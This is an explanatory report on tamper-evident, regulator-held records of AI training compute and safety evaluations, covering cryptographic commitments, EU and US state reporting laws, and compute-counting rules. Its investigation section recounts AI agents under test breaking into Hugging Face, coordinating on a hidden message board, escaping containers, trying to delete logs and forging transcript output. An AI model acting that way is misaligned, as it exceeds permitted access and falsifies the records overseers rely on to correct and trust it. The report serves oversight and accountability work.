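# Regulator-held, tamper-evident records of AI evaluations and training compute

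## What a regulator-held log is and what it can prove

A regulator-held log is a register in which a public authority keeps what AI developers file about their models, chiefly how much computation they used to train each one and how each one scored on safety tests. The register is tamper-evident if anyone who alters or deletes an old entry leaves a trace that a later reader can find. It would be tamper-proof only if nobody could alter or delete an entry at all. Logs of this kind are designed to be tamper-evident because very little on a computer is tamper-proof, since somebody usually has administrator rights or physical access to the machine.

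A tamper-evident log held by a regulator can prove that an entry has not changed since it arrived. The entry may still have been false when it was submitted, and an important run may never have been recorded.

### An investigation that relied on the developer's logs

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that pursue a task by issuing their own commands) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on July 19, six days after the break-in ended, and disclosed the incident on July 21. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produced the fullest outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices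 for the investigation. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had been exchanging messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI supplied the logs. The investigators worked mainly from about 1.2 million message board entries and some 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's commands, their outputs and the agent's written reasoning. They could request more data and received it several times, but they had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI chose the dates in scope and could redact non-public information from the published text. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* emphasized those terms, while METR praised OpenAI for being forthcoming. Both can be right, because the gaps in what the team could check would exist even if everyone acted in good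 faith.

OpenAI copied the message board on July 20. By July 19, according to OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, agents had administrator permissions on the cluster that ran the board's storage, so they could plausibly have edited or deleted messages. The investigators found agents that tried to do this but none that succeeded. They thought a material alteration was unlikely but did not rule it out. If someone else had held a copy from July 13, or even a fingerprint of one, it would have exposed any later change to the messages it covered.

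At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain forged passages. Agents had learned to break out of the sealed containers they ran in and take over the process that carried out their commands, so that a transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. In one case, the command shown should have printed REAL, but the transcript has SPOOFTEST instead. The output was already false when it reached the logging system, so nobody needed to edit the transcript afterwards. All the forgeries that METR found were small, obvious tests, but a sufficiently good forgery would leave no evidence to find.

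For its first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. To check how complete that set was, the team drew 100 messages at random from the board, identified 15 that concerned the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. It found the agents behind three of them. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied 1,196 transcripts selected with a plain text search, and with those the team believed it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between July 7 and July 13. The team could measure how much was missing because it could compare the transcripts with a separate record, the board, which a closer reading of the original 285 could not have replaced.

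### What a developer files, and why a regulator would want its own copy

A training run is the computation that produces a model. Over weeks or months, chips adjust the billions of numbers inside the model. The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it takes. Large runs take around 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. California's frontier AI law applies above that threshold, according to The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

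An evaluation run is one execution of a test on one version of a model under stated conditions. The record should include those conditions. In the July tests, for example, OpenAI switched off the cyber classifiers (filters that catch hacking requests) on its public model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Without a note saying so, readers could mistake the score for that of the public product.

A declaration is a developer's signed statement of facts about a training run, such as the number of operations it took. A log entry may hold a declaration, an evaluation result, or only a fingerprint of either.

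Today's reporting laws mostly give the regulator text written by the developer. California's, for example, requires large developers to send summaries of their risk assessments to the state every three months. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, argues that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside oversight. It says outsiders should be able to verify claims about training runs, evaluation results and computing resources, among others, and lists hard-to-falsify audit trails as one way to do so, alongside human audits, hardware mechanisms and whistleblower protection. Because sophisticated checks built into chips would take some years to spread, the brief proposes starting with cryptographic audit trails, self-reporting or both. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues for a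 running ledger of events during a model's training and use, so that auditors need not rely solely on static documentation.

The other reason for a separate copy is that questions arrive late. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) points out that regulators in fields such as clinical trials and finance want a trail they can inspect months or years after the event. In the Hugging Face case, a delay of a few weeks caused problems. When the investigators asked for broader datasets on August 3, OpenAI said it would need substantial additional time to reconstruct them. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, and the team had to estimate them because OpenAI said it could not feasibly restore them within its limits of time and computation. The Decoder reported that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let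 independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the findings. A duty to file records at the time would avoid some of this reconstruction.

### Unchanged, true, complete

Suppose a company called Larch trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. A rule requires extra tests for anything above 10^26, and Larch wants to avoid them, so it declares 8 × 10^25. The regulator's log works perfectly. Larch signs the entry, the regulator stores it within a minute, and several outside bodies keep fingerprints of the whole log.

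Four years later an inspector checks. The signature is Larch's. The fingerprints match. The figure is still 8 × 10^25, and it is still too low by a factor of nearly four. Every cryptographic check passes, because each one compares the entry with the entry as Larch filed it, and none compares it with what Larch's chips did. (Larch need not be lying, either. An engineer who forgets a month of computation produces an entry with the same defect.)

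If Larch does another training run and files nothing, the log will have no gap where that run should be. Entry 42 will follow entry 41 and both will verify, because the log only records a fingerprint when a declaration is filed.

A regulator-held log raises three separate questions: whether an entry has changed since filing, whether it was true when the developer filed it, and whether the set of entries is complete. Mathematics alone can answer only the first question.

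Showing that a log entry is true takes evidence from outside the log. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a trusted computer that can guarantee a program fetched its weather report from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York. A reader may still have good grounds to trust the website. There is less reason to trust Larch, which supplies its own number and gains if that number is low. Attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running, can supply some of the outside evidence, within limits.

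To check that a log is complete, an auditor needs a total to compare it against. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests using computing power as that total. If an auditor knows how a given set of chips was used, the unaccounted-for time limits how large a model the developer could have trained on them in secret. The reasoning is the same as with the message board and the transcripts, and it has the same weakness, because it covers only the chips the auditor knows about.

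The log still helps the inspector in Larch's case, because the company signed the false figure and cannot quietly revise it once the questions start. California's law allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer makes materially false statements about its compliance, and such a penalty is much easier to impose on a developer that cannot deny making the statement.

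### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing even one digit of the input gives a hash with no visible relation to the old one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. A regulator that holds only a file's 64-character hash can therefore check whether the file has changed, whatever its size, by hashing it again and comparing the two hashes.

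A digital signature links a log entry to the developer that signed it. The developer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature on the entry, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that entry. The developer then cannot plausibly disown the entry unless it claims that somebody stole the key, and the regulator cannot invent an entry in the developer's name. The signature does not show whether the entry is true.

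Sometimes a developer wants to commit to a figure now and reveal it later, perhaps because competitors can read the log. Filing only a hash of the figure doesn't keep it secret. Nobody can reverse the hash, but a competitor can hash every plausible figure and look for the match. If the figure has three significant digits and everyone knows the run used between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, there are 900 possible values for each power of ten, or 1,800 in total. A laptop can hash them all in a fraction of a second. Six digits would raise the count to 1.8 million, which would still take only seconds.

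A commitment repairs this with a secret random number. Write x for the figure, r for a random number of 256 bits, and H for the hash function. The developer files

c = H(r ‖ x)

where ‖ means that r and x stand end to end. The rival must now guess r as well, and r has about 10^77 possible values. To open the commitment, the developer hands over r and x, and the regulator computes the hash and compares it with c. The developer cannot substitute a more convenient figure at that stage, because it would need a different input with the same hash. Cryptographers say that the commitment is hiding (c gives away nothing useful about x) and binding (the developer can open c to only one x).

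Each entry needs a fresh r. If a developer reuses the same r and reveals it for one entry, anyone who sees it can test guesses at the figures in the others. If the developer loses r, or says that it has, the regulator is left with 64 characters that nobody can open, so a rule on commitments would have to treat a failure to open as a breach.

*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* proposes a log entry that contains commitments to the relevant inputs and outputs, a link to the rest of the log, and an authenticator that binds all the fields to one another. The link uses either a chain of hashes or a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes with a single value at the top.

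### Three places to keep the record

| Where the record sits | If the developer edits it later | If the developer loses or withholds it | What the regulator has without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's database | Outsiders may never notice | The record is gone | Nothing |
| The developer's database, with hashes at the regulator | The hash no longer matches | The regulator can show that a filing existed, but cannot read it | The existence and date of each filing |
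| A full copy at the regulator | The regulator still has the original | The regulator still has the original | The whole record |

Keeping a log in the developer's own database does very little to prevent tampering. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026) observes that whoever controls the infrastructure holding ordinary logs can edit or replace them unnoticed. Its author is building a log-signing tool and so has an interest in this point, but it holds for any database with an administrator. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, but its logging article does not use the word "tamper-proof".

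Lodging hashes with the regulator takes little effort, reveals almost nothing if the developer uses commitments, and stops the developer from revising records undetected. This works only if the hash reaches the regulator before the developer has a reason to change the record, because a hash sent after an edit will match the edited version. Somebody also has to keep the original file. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a system in which an AI model helps to score funding proposals. A checker confirms that the model read the right proposal by comparing a hash in the evidence bundle with the original file, which the agency's submission system holds. An AI developer under inspection, by contrast, holds the original itself, and the regulator has to ask for it.

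A regulator that holds a full copy doesn't need to ask the developer for the records, but full copies are bulky and put confidential information at risk. Most of the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing credits to analyse its material over six days. OpenAI withheld some quantities from the published report as intellectual property, and an authority with every developer's full files would be an attractive target for thieves. It is probably sensible to keep full copies of the short records, such as declarations and scores, and hashes of the raw transcripts behind them.

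Full custody also shifts the power to tamper from the developer to the regulator, whose staff can now alter or drop an entry. A developer facing a penalty has reason to worry about that. Hashes can also protect the developer if, on the day of filing, the regulator signs a receipt containing the hash of what it received.

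## What developers must report today and who keeps the records

Under the main AI reporting laws in Europe and the United States, developers file notices and summaries about their training runs and safety tests. They keep the underlying figures, test results and logs, which regulators do not routinely receive. No public authority is known to run a tamper-evident log of these filings.

| Law | Trigger | What the developer files | Recipient | Who holds the raw records | Rules on alteration and outside checks |
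|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training above 10^25 FLOP | Notice within two weeks; technical documentation on request | European Commission | Developer | Commission can evaluate the model; a voluntary code covers unintended alteration |
| California SB 53 (since 2026) | Training above 10^26 FLOP; for most duties, also revenue above $500 million | Quarterly risk summaries; incident reports within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Developer | Developer must justify changes to its safety framework in public; no compulsory audit |
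| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California | Ownership statement every two years; quarterly risk summaries; incident reports within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Developer | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | As in California | Yearly ownership statement; quarterly risk summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; redacted audit report | Emergency Management Agency; for incidents and audits, also the Attorney General | Developer | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

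### The European Union

The AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks) with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the law initially uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify the most advanced ones. Larch, the invented company that used 3 × 10^26 operations but reported 8 × 10^25, would exceed the threshold on either figure.

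A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the consolidated law on the Commission's *Article 52* page. The notice can therefore come before training ends. The Act's recital 112, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, explains that developers allocate computing resources in advance, so they can know early on whether a model will cross the threshold.

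The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which seems to be less than a full declaration of training compute. Larch could notify the Commission early in its run and show that the plan exceeds 10^25 before it knows the final total, which would turn out to be thirty times the threshold.

If the Commission learns of a model that nobody has notified it about, it can designate the model as having systemic risk. It must also publish a list of such models. Neither the power nor the list helps the Commission find a training run it doesn't know about.

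The final figures go in the technical documentation. Article 53 of the *EU AI Act* requires the developer to write this document, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, on request. Annex XI lists the contents, which include the computation used for training and, for models with systemic risk, the evaluation methods and results. This duty also covers models trained with far less compute than the notification threshold. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* describes the AI Office's rule of thumb, which treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

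The regulator is entitled to read both the compute figure and the test results, but until it asks, the developer may hold the only copy. The developer also has to keep revising this document, so a change to it is not suspicious in itself. An inspector who wants to know what the document contained last March needs a version from that time that the developer could not have altered since.

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills part of this gap. Developers can sign it or comply with its three chapters another way, as the lawyer Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Under the safety and security chapter, a signatory bringing a model to market gives the AI Office a model report on its risk assessment and evaluations. This report is the closest current European practice comes to a regulator's own copy of evaluation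 results, but the developer writes it and keeps the underlying transcripts.

Under the code's transparency chapter, signatories are expected to keep earlier versions of their documentation for ten years after a model reaches the market and to protect them from unintended alteration. These rules are sensible, but they leave the developer in charge of the archive. Signatories do not have to file a hash of each version with the AI Office, so the office would be unlikely to notice a deliberate change.

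### What the Commission can do with its new powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can first use Article 91 to request documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. Each request must warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and Article 101 caps those fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the cap would be $600 million.

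The AI Office sent its first requests on August 24, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, or on August 29, according to Mondaq. One set covered safety, security, external evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

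The AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after the summer's hacking incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that the Office wrote to them because it considered the documents they had disclosed voluntarily insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the incidents at all. Like METR's investigators, the AI Office began by asking the companies under scrutiny for their records after the event. Fines for misleading answers give companies a strong reason to be honest, but someone must still detect the misleading answers.

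The Commission is building secure test environments so that it can examine the most advanced models itself rather than rely only on developers' answers, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German outlet Heise. A new test could show that a model is more capable than its documentation suggests, but not what happened in an evaluation six months earlier on a version the developer has since replaced.

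The AI Act has a separate logging rule for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It covers records of a system's operation rather than of its training or safety tests. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, the rule starts in December 2027 for most high-risk systems and in August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

### California and New York

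SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Its threshold of 10^26 operations includes compute used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. Larch's true figure is above this threshold, so it must give California a series of documents. It would not have to give any if the false figure were correct.

Larch would not even have to state the false figure. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), uses training compute to determine who must report but does not require developers to disclose the amount. A developer that puts itself below the threshold reports nothing, so the state has no signed statement to use against it later.

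A developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. A developer that also has annual revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

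These summaries are the main disclosure about safety tests that California's law requires. Developers must publish them on their own websites but do not have to send the state a copy. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, which sets out how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The law has no equivalent rule for transparency reports. If a developer quietly rewrote a test summary a year after release, the state might have no original to compare it with, although a member of the public could have saved the page.

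The Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives two kinds of filing directly. Large developers send it summaries of the risks of using their own models internally, either quarterly or on another reasonable schedule they specify. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days of discovering them, and must report an incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury to a suitable authority within 24 hours. The state could spot a missing summary more easily than a missing incident report, because summaries have due dates. An incident report is due only after an incident, which the developer is usually the first to know about.

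A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must keep the unredacted information for five years, and an inspector could ask for it. The rule applies to the removed material and has no explicit requirement to keep raw test transcripts or the computing logs of a training run.

The $1 million limit on penalties for false statements also applies when a large developer fails to file a required document or report an incident. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the limit equals 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also publish and report, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers.

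The false-statement rule is also limited to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages that risk, and compliance with the safety framework. It excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A wrong compute figure does not clearly concern any of these three subjects, and the engineer who forgot a month of computation might well have a defence.

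The statute addresses the possibility that outsiders will struggle to tell whom it covers. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the statute's definitions every year and consider whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model meets them.

New York's version has the same thresholds, similar public reports and the same five-year rule. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The main additions are a shorter deadline for incident reports (72 hours) and a register of large developers.

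The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but the Act does not require it to cover training compute or test results. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially.

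A developer that fails to file the statement or correct false information in it faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The maximum penalty for breaching the other duties is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

New York can expand its reporting requirements more easily than California can. Its new office can set the form of the disclosure statement, require further information in it, and consider additional reporting requirements by regulation. The office could probably add signed compute declarations or hashes of evaluation records without new legislation, although a developer might contest how far that power extends.

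### Illinois and its auditors

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The law follows the same template, and according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three states have in effect created a national standard. Only Illinois requires an independent audit. Developers must file ownership statements from January 2027, and the audits start in 2028.

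The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire and pay an outside auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its safety framework and disclosure duties. An auditor could therefore compare a published test summary with the results behind it. The other two state laws don't require anyone outside the company to make that comparison.

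The auditor may leave with almost nothing, however. To protect trade secrets or security, the developer can require the review to take place on its premises and can restrict note-taking, copying files, and keeping or removing materials. A strict reading would let a developer stop the auditor from writing down a 64-character hash. If the developer changed a test record a month later, the auditor might have only the report and memory to compare with the new version.

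The developer must also keep the full audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must send a redacted copy to the Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General, and publish that copy with a summary. If either authority asks for access to the report, the developer may still apply the permitted redactions.

The audit also applies only to companies that already count as large frontier developers. If Larch understates its compute as below 10^26, it will not hire the auditor who might have found the mistake.

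Illinois requires developers to provide the summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format. The statute's stated purpose is to make claims about models easier to verify. This small change would help a future log, because a computer can find every difference between two such files if someone has kept the earlier one.

### Federal reporting in the United States

The federal government once planned to collect much more. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require reports, including safety test results, from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations. The order also required reports on large computing clusters, which officials could have compared with the training reports. The department proposed quarterly filings in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was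 final.

In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord does not replace legal reporting requirements, because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that broke its promise might be embarrassed, but it would not have committed a filing offence.

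### A proposal for national registries

The most detailed plan for a government-held record of this kind predates all three state laws. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose that each country keep a central database of its most advanced models. They point out that governments already register other risky products. The EU, for example, requires companies to register chemicals they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year.

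A developer would have to register a model before releasing it to the public. The entry would give the following:

- the developer's details, the model's functions and whether the model is open-source
- its size, its general architecture and the hardware used to develop it
- the computation spent on training, retraining and work after training
- the amount, type and origin of the training data
- the methods and results of the developer's evaluations
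- the security measures that protect the model, and how the developer monitors it after release

This is much closer to a declaration than anything the American states collect. It would put a compute figure and a set of test results in a government database even if no official had asked for them. Registration would not be a licence, and the developer would mostly report information it already had.

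Twice a year the developer would have to confirm that each entry was still accurate, or update it. Suppose Larch registers a false figure of 8 × 10^25 and confirms it every six months. After four years it has made the same false statement nine times, which makes a clerical error a much less convincing explanation. The fixed dates would also reveal a missing confirmation. A database that stores only the latest value would erase the old figure with each update, while a tamper-evident log would keep both.

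McKernon and colleagues propose that governments fine developers a percentage of annual turnover and that businesses be required to check that any advanced model they use is registered. The second method is clever because it gives every customer a reason to look for a missing entry. But customers could confirm only that the entry exists, not that its compute figure is right.

Registration before release also leaves out models that a developer uses only internally, which the state laws at least partly cover through quarterly summaries. To reduce paperwork, a developer could keep entries current only for the most capable models in each family, so the registry would be an incomplete record of training runs even if every developer complied.

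The accuracy of the entries would depend heavily on the developer's honesty. McKernon and colleagues describe an American register of dangerous biological agents in which officials confirm the information through inspections and run background checks on key staff. Their main recommendations for AI include no comparable checks, such as data centre visits. They want governments to run the registry directly, with little outsourcing, and to keep it confidential and secure. The regulator would then have its own copy, but few people outside the government could tell if an official changed it.

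## What a training-compute declaration counts

A training-compute declaration reports the total number of arithmetic operations that went into a model. Developers have to estimate this total, either from the chips they used or from the size of the model and its training data. They also have to decide which computation counts as part of the model. Two honest developers with identical projects could therefore declare totals on opposite sides of a legal threshold.

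### Estimating from the chips

The hardware-based estimate multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

The European Commission (2025) gives the formula C = N × L × H × U in its guidelines on the AI Act's compute thresholds. C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the most operations each chip could perform per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieved. If the number of chips changes partway through, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

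Suppose Larch trains a second model and wants to declare it honestly. It runs 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. Each chip has a peak of 10^15 operations per second, about the same as Nvidia's H100 chip working with 16-bit numbers, and utilisation is 40%:

20,000 × (7.776 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

A developer can support the number of chips with purchase records, inventories or cloud invoices, and how long they ran with billing hours and job logs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) found that cloud companies already record the hardware each customer rents and the hours it runs, because they need both for billing. Customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter those records. A developer that owns its data centre has no outside supplier keeping such records.

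The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet, but it depends on the number format. Chips typically work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If Larch trained in 8-bit and used the 16-bit peak in the formula, its estimate would be about half the true figure.

Utilisation is the hardest of the four to determine, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, gives a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models. That range alone would put Larch's run anywhere between 3.1 × 10^25 and 9.3 × 10^25. The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples, which is fine for an illustration, but a declaration needs measurements. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so Erben and colleagues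 suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster rather than demand a log from every chip.

### Estimating from the model and its data

The other estimate ignores the chips:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it processes during training. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

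Larch's model has 5 × 10^11 parameters and trains on 2 × 10^13 tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP

The saved model and its design files provide evidence for P, and the data-loading software's logs provide evidence for D. The logs have to count a token every time the model processes it. One model in the Commission's examples processed 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. Counting each token only once would make the estimate 164 times too low.

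The formula works for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token, so P should include only the active ones. If a tenth of Larch's parameters were active, the same tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 operations. The formula also leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text, but the omission is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's result of 3.8 × 10^25 operations with a detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

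Developers often treat model size (P) and data volume (D) as trade secrets, and cloud companies generally cannot see them. An outsider may therefore be able to check N and L but have to rely on the developer's own figures for P and D.

### What agreement between the estimates shows

Larch's two figures differ by less than 4%. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates, since a large gap could expose an error or an omission. If Larch had typed 2,000 chips instead of 20,000, for example, its hardware estimate would be about a tenth of the other one.

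Smaller mistakes are harder to spot. Across 23 pairs of estimates for real models, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. If Larch forgot to count a month of its 90-day run, the hardware estimate would fall to 4.1 × 10^25 and the two estimates would differ by a factor of 1.45, which would look like ordinary noise.

The estimates may also agree because one of them contains the other. Developers often work out utilisation from the number of tokens the model processes per second:

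U = (6 × P × tokens per second) ÷ (N × H)

If Larch puts this U into the hardware formula, N and H cancel out, leaving 6 × P × tokens per second × L, which equals 6 × P × D. The two estimates will then match no matter how many chips Larch claims to have used. A useful comparison needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as counters on the chips. Erben and colleagues also suggest that a regulator could make its own estimate from the electricity used in training.

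A developer determined to lie could still get past these checks. Larch declared about a quarter of the true compute for its first model, and it could have made both formulas agree by reporting a quarter of the chips and a quarter of the tokens. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the estimates cannot detect fraud when the developer supplies all the inputs. An inspector would need other evidence, such as the results of repeating part of the training.

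### When the counting rule decides the outcome

So far Larch has counted only the final training run. It also used 2 × 10^25 operations on discarded branches, versions of the model that it trained for a while and then abandoned. It used another 2.5 × 10^25 generating synthetic data, text that an older model wrote to train the new one. Including both raises the hardware-based total from 6.2 × 10^25 to about 1.07 × 10^26.

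If extra duties begin at 10^26, whether they apply to Larch depends on how its training compute is counted, even though nobody disputes which computations its chips performed.

The table compares three sets of rules. The Commission's guidelines explain how to apply the EU's thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* gives the position of an industry body whose members include major AI developers. Erben and colleagues adapt the Forum's rules to the AI Act.

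| Item | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded branches and failed runs | Leave out if they only taught the researchers something | Leave out | Leave out |
| Synthetic data | Count, unless the data are public | No specific rule | Leave out if other models could reuse the data |
| Distillation | Leave out the parent model's training | No specific rule | Leave out the parent's training, but count its work for the new model |
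| Reinforcement learning | Count, but leave out training of the reward model | No specific rule | Count, including the model's own practice attempts |
| Recomputation | Leave out | Leave out | No separate rule |
| Permitted error or omission | 30% of the reported figure | Approximations that change the total by less than 5% | Minor techniques that add up to less than 20% |
| Larch's total | 8.7 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^25, or 8.7 × 10^25 with synthetic data | 6.1 × 10^25 (an average of the two estimates) |

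Larch stays below 10^26 under all three. It crosses only if a regulator counts the discarded branches and the synthetic data together.

### Arguments over what to leave out

The argument for leaving out discarded branches is that nothing from them goes directly into the finished model. Erben and colleagues compare them to general research, which helps everyone who learns from it. Leaving them out seems reasonable when measuring one model's capabilities. But the branches still occupied Larch's chips, and an auditor who later tries to account for all the chip time in a data centre will find 2 × 10^25 operations missing from the declarations. The exclusion would also give Larch a reason to describe borderline work as an abandoned experiment.

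Recomputation causes less disagreement. To save memory, chips can discard intermediate results and calculate them again when they are needed later in training. The Commission and the Forum leave out this extra work because it doesn't make the model more capable, but counters on the chips still register it. If Larch repeated every forward calculation, it would perform about eight operations per parameter and token instead of six, and the counters would register 8 × 10^25 operations where the declaration gives 6 × 10^25. An inspector who didn't know about the recomputation might suspect Larch of hiding compute equal to a third of its declared total.

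The rule-makers disagree more sharply about synthetic data. The Commission wants developers to count the computation that generates private synthetic data, including any samples they reject. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it must count all 100, because it needed the full set to find those 10. Erben and colleagues would leave out the computation for data that another model could reuse. They argue that auditors would struggle to recognise synthetic text in a dataset, and that a company that makes its own data should not have a higher count than one that buys the same data. They concede that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

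The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because developers may not be able to tell it from other public text. On a literal reading, Larch could reduce its total by 2.5 × 10^25 by publishing its dataset, without changing the model.

In distillation, a new model learns from the outputs of a parent, which is often larger. If Larch used its first model as the parent, the new model's total would include none of the 3 × 10^26 operations that went into the first. Adding them to every descendant's total would count the same operations repeatedly, and Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to tell how much a helper model's training contributes to the new model's quality. Still, a model that learns from a powerful parent can be much more capable than its own compute suggests.

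A declaration can leave out even more computation when a model is trained by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training reinforces the successful ones. The attempts can take far more computation than the learning. AlphaGo Zero, a system that taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each practice move and about 10^11 to learn from it, according to Erben and colleagues. A declaration that counted only the learning would miss more than 99% of the total. Erben and colleagues count the attempts as training compute because they depend on the model's current state and would be of little use for training a different model.

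These choices mattered less when the EU was drafting the AI Act. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, then made up 90% to 99% of training compute. Distillation, synthetic data, reward models and reasoning training can now make up a significant share, and regulators' rules often don't count them.

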